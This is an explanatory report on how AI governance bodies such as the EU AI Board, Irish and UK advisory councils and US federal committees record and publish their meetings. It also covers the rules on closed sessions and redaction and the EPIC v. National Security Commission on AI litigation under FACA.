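# Published minutes and recorded reasons for closed sessions in AI governance bodies

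## AI governance bodies and the records their meetings leave

An AI governance body is a group that meets to make, advise on or supervise rules and decisions about artificial intelligence, whether in a government, between governments or inside a company. Outsiders can learn a lot about the meetings of some of these bodies and very little about others. According to the European Commission, a public register holds the agendas, participant lists and minutes of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where EU governments advise on applying the EU's AI Act. The White House's AI task force first met in October 2026, and the press learned what it had agreed from the White House's own account, on which NDTV based *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

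Minutes are a body's approved written record of what it discussed and decided. A readout is a short account of a meeting by whoever organised it, usually published the same day, and nobody has a duty to make it complete. The White House (2025) published one for its AI Education Task Force meeting on 11 December 2025, giving the meeting's purpose and naming the chair and three outside speakers. If an official had disagreed with one of the speakers, minutes might have recorded it, but the writer of a readout can leave it out without breaking any rule. Some readouts use the word in their titles, like the *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A body can have both kinds of record. The European Commission posts short news items on the EU board's meetings, such as *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), and the minutes also go to the register.

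### Who meets, and what they decide

A regulator's board adopts rules that others must obey. In July 2025, for example, the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the state's regulations on automated decision-making technology.

An advisory committee decides only what to recommend. The US National AI Advisory Committee advises the president. *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list from NIST, the federal standards institute, includes the committee's findings on police field tests of AI tools and its recommendations on AI safety and on privacy and civil rights. A scientific panel supplies technical judgement to a body that has to act on it. The EU appointed one in 2026 to support the Commission and the AI Board, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports.

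An executive task force is a group of officials who coordinate departments and divide work among them. The White House task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Director of National Intelligence leads it alongside officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

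A treaty committee agrees the wording of an international convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, gave this job to its Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee drafted the first AI treaty over two years, with the EU and 11 non-member states also taking part, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts. (CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.)

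Company boards of directors supervise managers, and some have recently been given the task of reviewing AI safety controls. Six companies agreed to such board reviews in a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies aim to have an independent board committee meet on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

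### One meeting from notice to publication

The California board's meeting of 24 July 2025 left an unusually full trail, so it serves well as an example.

The record of a meeting starts with its notice. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2025) gave the date, the room in Sacramento, a video link and a telephone number. This was an open meeting, which the body announces in advance and the public may attend or watch. Anyone could join by video under a pseudonym. The agenda's ten items included the automated decision-making rules (item 5) and a closed session (item 9), meaning a meeting, or part of one, from which the body excludes the public or its usual observers.

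The California Privacy Protection Agency generally posts its agendas at least ten days before a meeting. By early December 2026, it had posted the agenda for its December 17 meeting. The lead time matters because California's open-meeting law for state bodies bars members from taking up a subject that is not on the agenda. If a member of the public raises such a subject during the general comment period, the board may only listen or decide to put it on a later agenda.

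The agency's page for the meeting, *July 24, 2025 Board Meeting* (2025), also holds the proposed text of the rules, a draft statement of the reasons for them, an appendix that summarises and answers public comments, and a form on costs. Board members and the public could read the same documents before the discussion began.

Attendance comes next. In Sacramento, a moderator called the roll, all five members answered, and the chair declared a quorum, the minimum number a board needs to act. Bodies record this step as a roll call or an attendance list, and the lists vary in detail. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for a three-day meeting of its AI committee gives people's names and posts, whereas the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), a set of minutes, identifies the national delegations only by country code.

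The discussion itself left a recording and a word-for-word transcript. The transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) runs to 208 pages. It includes details that no minute-taker would keep, such as the chair welcoming everyone to a meeting in San Francisco and shortly afterwards saying, correctly, that it is in Sacramento. It also includes every question a member put to staff in open session. Because the transcript is so long, someone who wants to know only what the board decided about automated decisions has to search for that part.

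The agency keeps a *Summary table of motions* for that reader. Motion 25-07, to adopt the rules, passed 5-0-0. The entry gives the motion's exact wording, including a power for staff to withdraw the rules from the state's legal review if they saw a serious risk of rejection. The table does not show how each member voted. This doesn't matter when the vote is unanimous, but a March 2024 motion to move draft rules on the same subject towards formal rulemaking passed by three votes to two, and the table does not identify the two. Attributed minutes, which record which member took which position, would supply the names. Without them, a reader has to go back to the recording or transcript.

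The page for the July meeting lists no minutes at all, so the last steps are easier to follow elsewhere. In most bodies an official writes a draft after the meeting, members check it, and it becomes the approved record once they agree to it. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) catch this happening: at its virtual meeting on 21 January the council reviewed the minutes of the previous meeting and approved them unanimously. Until then a text is provisional and may change. An unofficial copy of the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), from a newer committee on digital technologies, bears the date 8 June for a meeting that ended on 17 April, and still has the word "draft" on its cover. (The Council of Europe calls these documents meeting reports. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) for its AI committee sets out the items discussed and the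 decisions taken, much as minutes would.)

Minutes can take months to appear. Wales's Strategic AI Advisory Group (2025) lists the date of each meeting and the date its minutes were published. The minutes of July 2025 took 90 days and those of March 2026 took 18. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS, 2026) took 60 days to publish summary minutes of its AI advisory panel's first meeting. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* (2025), a page dated 2 May 2025, includes five sets of minutes from the Irish council's 2024 meetings. Unless they had been published elsewhere earlier, the oldest appeared more than fifteen months after the meeting.

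Part of the wait comes from approval, since a body that approves minutes only at its next meeting cannot publish them sooner. The Welsh Government (2025) therefore advises public bodies to consider agreeing the text between meetings when the gap is three months or more. This wait differs from delayed release, in which a body deliberately withholds a full record for a fixed period before publishing it.

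### Attendance, record and explanation

It is clearer to ask who may attend a body's meetings, what record it publishes, and what explanation it gives when it withholds either than to ask, as people tend to, whether the body is "transparent", because the answers to the three questions often differ.

| Meeting | Who may attend | What the public can read | Explanation for what is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
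| California Privacy Protection Agency board, July 2025 | Anyone, except during one closed item | Agenda, papers, transcript, table of votes | Legal grounds for the closed item, on the agenda |
| North Carolina AI Leadership Council, January 2026 | Anyone may listen; only members speak | Minutes with members' names | The minutes mention no closed part |
| European AI Board, under its standing rules | Members, observers and invited experts | Agenda, participants, minutes | A general confidentiality rule; no duty to explain a particular cut |
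| White House task force with six companies, in CNA's report of December 2026 | Officials and company representatives | A White House statement | None reported |

The European AI Board meets in private, but the public can read the minutes in its register. The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) allow officials to redact the minutes before publication and do not require them to publish a reason for each removal.

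Access can also change within a single body's work. Businesses, academics and civil society groups took part in the Council of Europe's treaty committee as observers. Yet CAIDP, which had campaigned for a transparent process, complained that non-member states had got non-governmental organisations excluded from the drafting and set up a secretive procedure for the negotiations. This is one side's account, from a group with a stake in the matter, but it suggests why such bodies are hard to classify, since observers may be allowed into the plenary but not the drafting. North Carolina's minutes leave a similar but smaller doubt. The public could listen to the January meeting, which then broke into four subcommittees, but the minutes do not make clear whether the public could listen to those too.

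A governance body can likewise publish plenty of material about a meeting without revealing its members' views. The Georgia AI Advisory Council's *AI Advisory Council January 2026* (2026) provides a summary of the agenda and the presentation slides for the council's January 2026 meeting. These show what the council planned to discuss, but not what members thought of it.

The formal kind of explanation is recorded reasons, a written statement of why a body closed a session, who decided to close it and on what ground. The body may publish the statement or keep it on file. California's agenda came close to this for item 9, which covered personnel matters and legal advice on litigation, by listing the section of the state code that permits a closed session for each.

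The reasons for closing a meeting are easily confused with the reasons for a decision. Process transparency means letting outsiders see the deliberation itself, as California did with its public meeting and transcript. Rationale transparency means telling outsiders the reasons for a decision, which doesn't require showing them the deliberation. California provided this too, through the agency's draft statement of reasons for the new rules. Another regulator could provide only one of the two, by debating in private and publishing a thorough statement of reasons, or by debating in public and never explaining the result.

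The usual grounds for withholding records are the same as in other fields. The Welsh Government, for example, cites security and commercially sensitive data in its principles and urges care with personal data. Some AI bodies must also consider information hazards, which are risks of harm from true information becoming known. When the White House task force met the six companies in December 2026, they discussed, among other subjects, recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on the security of cryptography. A full and accurate account of how such discoveries work might help an attacker.

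### Records on request and records published unasked

A document missing from a body's website may still be available on request. Freedom of information laws give people a right to ask a public body for records it holds, and the body must then release them or rely on an exemption. Under a duty to publish, the body must publish the record whether or not anyone has asked for it.

Article 16 of the EU board's rules requires the AI Office, the Commission unit that serves as the board's secretariat, to publish agendas, lists of participants and minutes. Under Article 17 of the same rules, the EU's general regulation on access to documents governs requests for any other document the board holds. In Wales the duties come from separate statutes, since most public bodies there are subject to both the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and a 1960 Act on public admission to meetings. In the United States,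 the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires many federal advisory groups to meet in the open and publish their records.

Published records are much easier to obtain than records released on request. To request a record, a person has to suspect that it exists, describe it, and wait while an official decides. One applicant may obtain a document that nobody else ever sees. Publishing the record makes it available to everyone at once, including people who did not know to look for it. The US national advisory committee's archive list from January 2025 falls somewhere between the two, with entries for the committee's reports and an e-mail address for anyone seeking agendas or minutes that are not listed.

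One advantage of requests is that they can reach records a body doesn't publish. The Welsh principles allow a board to produce a summary for the public and fuller minutes, with details of who spoke, for its own use. Only a request is likely to bring out the fuller version, and an exemption may block its release. But a right to request records generally covers only what a body already holds, so it doesn't help if nobody took minutes. Rules that require a body to keep an adequate record therefore matter as much as rules on who may read it.

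## What minutes contain and how much they reveal

A body that keeps a record of its meetings can choose among five common forms. From least to most revealing, they are the readout, the action list, summary minutes, attributed minutes and the transcript. An action list contains only tasks, usually with a name and a deadline for each. Summary minutes give the main points of a discussion and its outcome without identifying who expressed each view. Attributed minutes add the names, and a transcript records every word.

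### One exchange in five forms

An invented example shows the differences. An advisory board is considering an AI model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Two hospitals are trying the model out, and the health ministry wants to extend it to twenty. After the meeting, the ministry issues a readout:

> The board met on Tuesday to discuss the safe use of AI in hospitals. Members welcomed the progress of the pilot and agreed on next steps.

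A reader can tell from the readout that the board met and roughly what it discussed, but not that the ministry had made a proposal or that the board had postponed it.

The action list is no longer, but it is more useful:

> Secretariat to obtain the supplier's full results for patients over 80 by 1 March. The two pilot hospitals to carry on meanwhile.

Anyone who knew of the plan for twenty hospitals could work out that it was on hold and guess that the problem involved older patients. They still couldn't tell whether anyone had argued for going ahead.

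Summary minutes bring in the argument:

> The board discussed extending the model to twenty hospitals. Some members were concerned that it had missed urgent cases among older patients. Others pointed out that waiting times had fallen. The board postponed its decision until it had the supplier's full results.

The reader now has the proposal, a reason on each side and the outcome. But "some members" could be one person or nearly everyone.

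Attributed minutes of the same discussion might read:

> Dr Lind opposed the extension because the model had missed urgent cases among patients over 80. Mr Okoro supported it because waiting times had fallen. Professor Tan wanted to see the full results first. The board postponed its decision, with Mr Okoro dissenting.

With the names, a journalist could check whether Okoro had ever worked for the supplier, and a patients' group could compare his position with the one he took at the next meeting. The names also make it clear that he was alone.

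In the transcript, Dr Lind begins, "It missed nine of the sixty urgent cases over eighty. I can't vote for that." Mr Okoro answers, "Waits are down by an hour. And how many do tired nurses miss? We've never counted." Professor Tan says, "I came here to vote yes. Nobody told me about the nine," and the chair explains that the supplier sent the figures only on Friday.

Only the transcript includes the 15 per cent error rate and Okoro's better argument, that the board had no human error rate to compare it with. It also shows that Tan changed her mind during the meeting and that at least one member had arrived without the main evidence. A tactful minute-taker would probably leave out that last point, although it matters a lot to anyone judging how well the board works.

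The order of the five forms is only a rough guide, because it combines how much detail a record contains with whether it connects views to people. A record can attribute remarks that hardly matter. In Ireland, the minutes of the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum (2026) attribute several remarks to an official by first name, including a minister's apologies for lateness and news of a bill's progress. A record can also name everyone who attended without attributing any remarks to them.

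Few bodies say what their summaries omit. One exception, from outside AI, is the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative, which sets standards for the aluminium industry and puts the rules for its board summaries at the top of each one (ASI, 2025). The summaries attribute nothing to individuals and give decisions without the deliberation behind them. They also omit personnel matters, financial approvals, small items and "sensitive, premature or evolving discussions". Under those rules, the hospital discussion might be left out completely, since the board hadn't finished with it. But readers of ASI's summaries at least know that the board may have discussed subjects that don't appear in them.

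### The European AI Board's rules

The European AI Board's September 2024 rules of procedure require much more than a readout. Under Article 11, minutes must cover the discussion of each agenda item and be "meaningful and complete, reflecting a summary of the discussion". The rules don't explain how a summary can be complete, so the AI Office, which drafts the minutes under the chair's responsibility, has a good deal of freedom. It must send the minutes to members within 30 days of the meeting and at least 14 days before the next one. It must also send them a list of action points within ten days. The rules set no deadline for publication.

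Members have seven days to object to draft minutes. Read literally, the sentence on objections treats minutes as accepted if members *have* sent an objection. This seems to be a mistake, and the intended rule is presumably that minutes are accepted if members have not objected.

Article 12 helps to explain why the minutes identify delegations by country code. The attendance list shows organisations or authorities, and the AI Office may include a representative's name only with that person's consent. The public register, however, must list the Board's members by name. An outsider can therefore learn who represents a country, but not whether that person attended or sent an alternate.

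The public never attends the Board's meetings, so the Board can exclude only observers and guests. The European Data Protection Supervisor is a permanent observer, as are Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under Article 9(7), the chair may exclude observers from particular items or a whole meeting if members request it before the Board adopts its agenda. Neither the members nor the chair has to give a reason.

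The same rules require reasons for much smaller matters. Three member states that want to add an agenda item must make a reasoned request, as must a member who wants to bring more experts than the limit allows. When a sub-group invites an outside expert, its chair must tell the Board why. Even a claim for travel expenses needs written reasons. A similar requirement would have been simple to add to Article 9(7).

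Observers who had to leave the meeting for an item later receive minutes that omit it. Before publication, the AI Office makes a separate round of cuts under Article 16(3), in consultation with the chair. It doesn't have to give reasons for these cuts or mark where it made them.

Another EU body does slightly better. *106th Plenary meeting* (2025), minutes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), opens with a notice that the board has redacted some points to protect interests including international relations, personal data, commercial interests, investigations and its own decision-making. But the notice doesn't link any redaction to a specific interest, and the list is broad enough to fit almost anything. A body could instead mark each redaction with the interest it protects.

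The published minutes matter more because Article 13 of the AI Board's rules forbids members, observers, experts and their staff to disclose information they acquire or exchange in meetings. The article refers to the AI Act's confidentiality provisions, which may narrow the ban, but its wording covers ordinary remarks as well as trade secrets. A delegate who thinks the minutes misrepresent a discussion can ask for a correction within seven days, but would risk breaching the article by publishing a different account.

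The duty to publish agendas and minutes online doesn't clearly extend to the Board's sub-groups, where national officials work on particular subjects such as standards. Article 16 requires the register to list the sub-groups, their members and their observers, but for agendas and minutes it mentions only "the meetings of the Board". The drafters could have included sub-groups there, as they did in Article 11, which requires minutes for both. The AI Office can still choose to publish sub-group minutes, and outsiders can request them.

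This gap grows as the Board delegates more work to sub-groups. By March 2025 it had set up two waves of them, and in July the AI Office asked governments for nominations to a third, in a letter titled *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has posted three reports by the standards sub-group, including one based on an internal survey with one response from each national delegation. Such a report gives the combined findings, but any argument over what to include would appear only in the sub-group's minutes.

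### The minutes of 24 March 2025

The Board's third meeting lasted from 10.00 to 16.45, and the minutes take up four pages. The European Commission dated them 23 April 2025, the last day of the 30-day limit. The attendance list has codes for every member state except Romania, and it also includes an unexplained "EU". Romania may have been absent, or someone may have mistyped a code.

The phrase "several AI Board members" appears six times. For example, several members stressed the importance of technical standards, and several wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. The request for more consultation was a criticism of how the Commission was preparing the AI Act's guidelines and codes, so it matters how many members shared it. "Several" could mean three governments or 14, and 14 would have been enough to carry a motion, because each member state has one vote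 and a simple majority decides. The public would have learned much more if the minutes had given a number, which would not have identified anyone.

The decisions also reveal little about how strongly members felt. The Board took nearly all of them by consensus, which its rules allow the chair to declare whenever no member objects. A government that disliked a proposal but let it pass would look the same in the minutes as one that had pressed for it.

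The minutes are most informative about next steps. After the complaint about consultation, they list two online briefings, on 3 and 28 April, with the subject and audience of each. A careful reader can see that governments had asked for more time and a bigger say, and that the Commission's recorded response was to offer them briefings. After the discussion of national authorities, the AI Office committed to writing guidance on penalties, and the Board agreed to put standards on its next agenda.

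The item on AI safety contains much less. The AI Office's safety team gave a technical briefing on recent developments in AI, members asked questions and made comments, and there was "a keen interest" in closer collaboration on safety. None of the entry's four sentences identifies a specific development, question or comment. The other main items end with a list of next steps, but this one has none, so it records no action that a reader could follow up. The briefing may have included confidential material, or it may have been a survey of published research that the minute-taker didn't think worth summarising, and a reader can't tell which from the entry.

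Near the end of the meeting, one member made suggestions about the level of detail in the minutes, and others commented. The Board then agreed that a member who wanted its position in the minutes would have to say so while speaking. The minutes don't show which member made the suggestions or whether it wanted more detail or less.

Under this agreement, anonymity is the default and a government has to ask for attribution. If later minutes name France, for example, readers know it wanted its position to be public. If they don't, France may have agreed with everyone, kept quiet, or argued hard without asking to be named. Attributed positions will therefore tend to be those that governments want to be publicly associated with. Governments may also speak more freely when they can stay anonymous, which is the usual argument for leaving names out.

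The item numbers run from 0 to 4 and then continue with 6, 7 and 9. Under Article 16(3), officials could have cut items 5 and 8 without saying so, but a withdrawn item, a numbered coffee break or a simple mistake would leave the same gaps. The minutes do contain mistakes. For example, the summary at the top correctly describes the meeting as the Board's third, but the opening item describes it as the second. Until someone compares the minutes with the agenda, which the AI Office also has to publish, the gaps are not evidence of secrecy.

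The European Commission's *Comitetul pentru IA se reunește pentru a treia sa reuniune*, the Romanian version of its news item on the meeting, does not mention any subject missing from the minutes either. This is only weak evidence that the minutes are complete, because officials would be unlikely to mention a confidential item in a news story.

The readout describes the morning in the past tense and the afternoon in the future tense. It lists decisions the Board was expected to take on joint communication and on help with compliance, but doesn't report whether the Board took them. It does name the chair as Dariusz Standerski, a Polish secretary of state for digital affairs, where the minutes have only "PL". The European Commission's news item on the previous meeting, *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024), is dated 9 December but describes a meeting on 10 December in the past tense, including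 the adoption of terms of reference for the sub-groups. Either the date is wrong or officials wrote up the meeting before it took place.

### Later meetings and requests to observe

By November 2026 the Board had met ten times. The European Commission's news item on the seventh meeting, in March 2026, covers a second draft of the code on labelling AI-generated content, on which there were "questions and answers", and three reports that members "discussed and endorsed". It mentions no criticism of the Commission and no disagreement between governments. The 2025 minutes are vague, but they do include the complaint about consultation. Someone who read only the news items would miss such complaints.

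Readers have to look up the minutes separately in the register. The minutes of a related body, the European Board for Digital Services, are easier to find. The European Commission's page *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2025) includes downloads of the attendance list and minutes from the board's June 2025 meeting.

At the March 2025 meeting, the Board also considered two requests from outsiders to observe. The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators asked to join the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision, and members agreed by consensus. The secretariats of the European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees asked to observe the Board itself. Members asked questions, made comments and decided "to further analyse the request". The minutes record no arguments for or against it. This omission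 is important because the Parliament had helped to write the AI Act and its staff wanted to watch governments advise on how to apply it.

A December 2026 version of the Commission's page on the Board mentions only the data protection supervisor and the three non-EU countries as observers. This suggests that the Parliament's staff had not obtained a permanent seat, though the rules also allow observers to attend individual meetings. The Parliament does have other contact with the AI Office, whose director has briefed its working group on the AI Act, but this does not let it hear what national governments say to one another. Members of the working group then report to committee, and the Parliament puts video of those reports online.

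The Board could change its rules. At the March meeting, one representative proposed a new sub-group to review them, and the Board created it. The rules also required a review in September 2026, two years after their adoption, and required the Board to decide by January 2026 how it would choose its chair. MLex's *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* reported that plans for an elected chair had stalled and that the rotation would probably continue until June. Cyprus did chair the March 2026 meeting, although the 2024 text names chairs only up to the end of 2025. The Board may have amended that text or continued the rotation without amending it. Any review would be a good opportunity to add a duty to give reasons for excluding observers and redacting minutes, and to clarify the position of sub-groups.

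### Irish and British advisory bodies

Advisory bodies in Ireland and Britain have less power than a regulator, and their minutes matter for a different reason. Outsiders can't check whether ministers followed a body's advice unless the body records it.

Ireland's AI Advisory Council lists separate minutes for eight meetings, five in 2024 and three between March and September 2025. With a regular series like this, a reader can follow a subject from one meeting to the next. When the council first met, the minister responsible described it as a "sounding board" for government, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise. The department also gave it a second role, developing its own programme of advice. The minutes could show which subjects ministers had brought to the council and which it had chosen for itself.

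In Britain, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), a government unit for the responsible use of data and AI, published minutes of its advisory board's meeting of 20 June 2023. The minutes name the six members who attended and the three who sent apologies, but attribute every opinion to "The Board". For example, "The Board" flagged the need to involve diverse groups early and suggested using an evaluation matrix to judge how reliable algorithmic tools are. The chair's initials appear only where he welcomes people, invites presentations or closes the meeting. Readers therefore can't tell a point that one person made in passing from a unanimous view. The EU's "several members" is vague, but it allows for the possibility that others didn't share the view.

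Some of the content is still quite frank. The advisory board discussed the need to monitor and evaluate AI "in the context of no clear regulatory oversight", which is an awkward phrase for a government website. A critic of government policy could use it without knowing who said it, so minutes without attribution can still reveal something if the minute-taker keeps the substance.

The summary minutes from GDS record very little of what its independent advisers told the government, and they don't attribute any of it by name. They cover the first meeting of the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, on 2 March 2026, in five paragraphs. Members discussed what the panel should achieve and what questions it should put to teams that build AI systems, but the minutes include none of the questions. The meeting ended with an exercise to choose areas for scrutiny, but the minutes don't list them. The minister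 is the only person whose opinions appear under his own name. He spoke about better public services and the need to keep public confidence. First meetings are often about procedure, so later minutes may contain more.

Sensitive subject matter doesn't seem to be the reason some bodies leave names out of their minutes. The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel (2025) lists attendees and their employers in its minutes for 3 December 2025, including an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a co-founder of Article 36, which campaigns against certain weapons. In Wales, the Strategic AI Advisory Group (2026) also gives the affiliations of those at its March 2026 meeting, including Microsoft UK and the Wales TUC, a trade union body. These lists don't show who argued for what, but they let the public see which interests were represented.

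### The signatory taskforce, the scientific panels and the forum

The EU has several other AI bodies, and on one of them companies sit with their regulator. Providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many kinds of task) may sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, 21 companies have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI has signed one chapter. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

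The taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026, and the AI Office published a report on 3 August, according to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Press accounts of the report differ in tone. The German article presents the meeting as consequential, with the AI Office laying down that companies may use the code's "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the AI Office as discussing how information about the real-world use of models "could support" the monitoring of risks. A company's lawyers need to know whether the AI Office was announcing how it would read the code or only exploring ideas. The companies' replies would help settle this and would also show the public how strongly the industry had objected.

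When experts were drafting the code in 2024, the organisers handled a similar problem differently. The experts held workshops with the AI companies, and the European Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone in the drafting plenary. This is less than publication, but rights-holders and campaign groups in the plenary, who are the most likely to read minutes closely, could then see what the companies had asked for and object to it.

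The AI Act's scientific panel and advisory forum are newer. The panel met in person for the first time at its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The forum has five permanent members, including the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2026), and 174 other members from companies, universities and civil society. It first met in June 2026 and met again on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

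*The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the forum must publish an annual report on its activities and that the register has details of its meetings. An annual report is a poor substitute for minutes because it can come out months after the Commission has acted on the forum's advice, when its writers already know which parts of that advice proved awkward. Vague wording is also a bigger problem in a forum this large. If minutes record only that "several members" of a body of 179 oppose a guideline, readers can't tell whether those members are AI companies or consumer groups. The minutes could name the sector and leave out the person.

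The main regular product of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 with 40 members, is also an annual report. A scientific report can set out evidence and uncertainty in far more detail than minutes would. But because the members agree on the text, readers may not learn which findings they argued over or what they dropped to reach agreement.

The table compares the records for which attribution, detail or delay is reasonably clear.

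| Record | Attribution of views | Detail | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board, March 2025 (European Commission) | "Several members"; a member may ask for its position to appear | Four pages, fullest on decisions and next steps | Dated 30 days after the meeting |
| Ireland's AI Advisory Council, 2024–25 | The list of minutes gives only meeting dates | Separate minutes for eight meetings | Over 15 months for the oldest, unless published elsewhere earlier |
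| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, June 2023 | "The Board"; attendance list has names | Short points under each item | Last updated in October 2023; first publication undated |
| GDS panel, March 2026 | None for panel members; the minister's remarks appear under his name | Five paragraphs, no list of priorities | 60 days |
| Signatory taskforce, July 2026 (*Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*) | The article relays the AI Office's positions | Specific measures of the code | 17 days |

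Longer waits did not produce more detailed minutes. GDS took 60 days to publish five paragraphs, while the AI Office had four pages on the AI Board's meeting ready in half that time. Since part of the wait comes from approval, a body could publish its action list within days, once the chair had checked it, and publish the fuller minutes later. AI Board members must already receive a list of action points within ten days, but the Board's rules don't require anyone to publish it.

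## Which public bodies must meet in the open

In the United States, whether a federal body must meet in public depends on who created it, who sits on it and what it is for, and very little on how much its work matters. A panel of outside experts on a minor research programme may have to announce every meeting in advance, while a group of senior officials deciding how to respond to dangerous AI systems may be allowed to meet in private and publish nothing.

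### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers

Congress passed FACA in 1972 because the executive branch was taking advice from a great many boards, councils and commissions. It thought these groups were useful but wanted the public to know what they were doing. The US District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the act's main provisions in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Congress has renumbered the sections since then, but the test is the same. A group is an advisory committee if it meets four conditions:

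1. It is a "committee, board, commission, council, conference, panel, task force, or other similar group", or a subgroup of one.
2. A statute or reorganisation plan created it, or the president or a federal agency "established or utilized" it.
3. Its purpose is to provide "advice or recommendations" for the president, an agency or a federal official.
4. At least one member comes from outside the permanent federal workforce. The act excludes any group whose members are all "full-time, or permanent part-time" federal officials or employees.

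None of the four conditions mentions the group's subject, budget or influence.

An advisory committee's meetings "shall be open to the public", and it must give notice of them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It must keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. Without waiting for a request, it must also let the public inspect and copy the documents "made available to or prepared for or by" the committee, including drafts and working papers, unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies.

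A committee can close all or part of a meeting by following a set procedure. For example, NIST (2026) announced that the committee that advises it on its policies, organisation and budget would hold a partly closed meeting on 16 June.

Congress can also exempt a body by name. The defence law that created the AI commission in the 2020 case exempted a different group, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from both FACA and FOIA. The same law removed the public's rights to attend meetings of the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee and inspect its documents, but kept the committee's duty to publish notices. Read literally, the law requires the committee to announce meetings that the public can't attend. A year later, Congress exempted the advisory board of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. The Secretary of Homeland Security used a separate power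 to exempt that department's AI board.

A group's name is a poor guide to whether it must meet in the open, as two AI task forces show. In 2021 the White House chose the members of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force from government, companies and universities, and the group served as a federal advisory committee, according to OODA Loop's *White House Forms Team to Develop Blueprint for National AI Infrastructure* (2021). In December 2025 the White House listed the members of the AI Education Task Force as four cabinet secretaries, the director of the National Science Foundation and several presidential aides. If the list is complete and they all hold permanent posts, the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply to that task force.

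### EPIC v. National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and the head of Google's cloud AI business, and their companies stood to gain from federal spending on AI.

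The full commission met in private five times, on 11 March, 20 May, 11 July and 24 October 2019, and on 15 January 2020. It announced none of these meetings in the Federal Register and published few details at the time, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The working groups also met in private, and the commission received more than 100 briefings in its first year.

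EPIC asked the Defense Department for records and access to meetings in February 2019, and made a similar request to the commission in September. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued on 27 September. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order the immediate release of records, because EPIC hadn't shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm.

The first ruling on the law came on 3 December 2019 and concerned FOIA. The government argued that the commission was not an "agency", so FOIA didn't apply to it. McFadden disagreed, because FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and Congress had described the commission in almost those words. In the same law, Congress had also exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FOIA, but not this commission.

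The commission began releasing records in late January 2020. But FOIA gave EPIC the right only to see existing documents, not to attend meetings, and the commission had held its fifth closed meeting six weeks after the ruling.

After this defeat, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it couldn't also be an advisory committee. On 1 June 2020 McFadden rejected this argument too and ruled that both laws applied.

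McFadden started with FACA's definition of an advisory committee. The body fit because it was a commission established by statute to make recommendations to the president and Congress. Congress had exempted other bodies from FACA in the same law, but it didn't exempt this one then or when it extended the commission's life in 2019. McFadden took the omission to be deliberate.

McFadden answered the argument about agencies by separating two definitions. The older one requires "substantial independent authority", which usually means the power to make binding decisions or to compel evidence. In 1974 Congress adopted a wider definition for FOIA alone. The commission could only study and recommend, so it was an agency under the wider definition but not the older one. Earlier courts had said that a body can't be both an agency and an advisory committee, but they had been considering the older definition.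 McFadden didn't decide whether a body with independent authority could also be an advisory committee, although the Justice Department's legal office has said it can't. If the office is right, FACA wouldn't have covered the commission had it held that authority.

The government also argued that the members were all permanent part-time federal employees. Congress had made them federal employees, but it had also called the commission "a temporary organization" and appointed them only for its lifetime, so McFadden concluded that they were temporary. He also found that they worked intermittently, not part-time, because they all had other jobs and the full commission met every other month. He cited a 1993 appeals court decision about President Clinton's health care task force, in which the judges warned that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could hire private citizens for two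 days and then count them as government employees. Without this reasoning, almost any panel of executives could meet in private if an agency put its members on the payroll.

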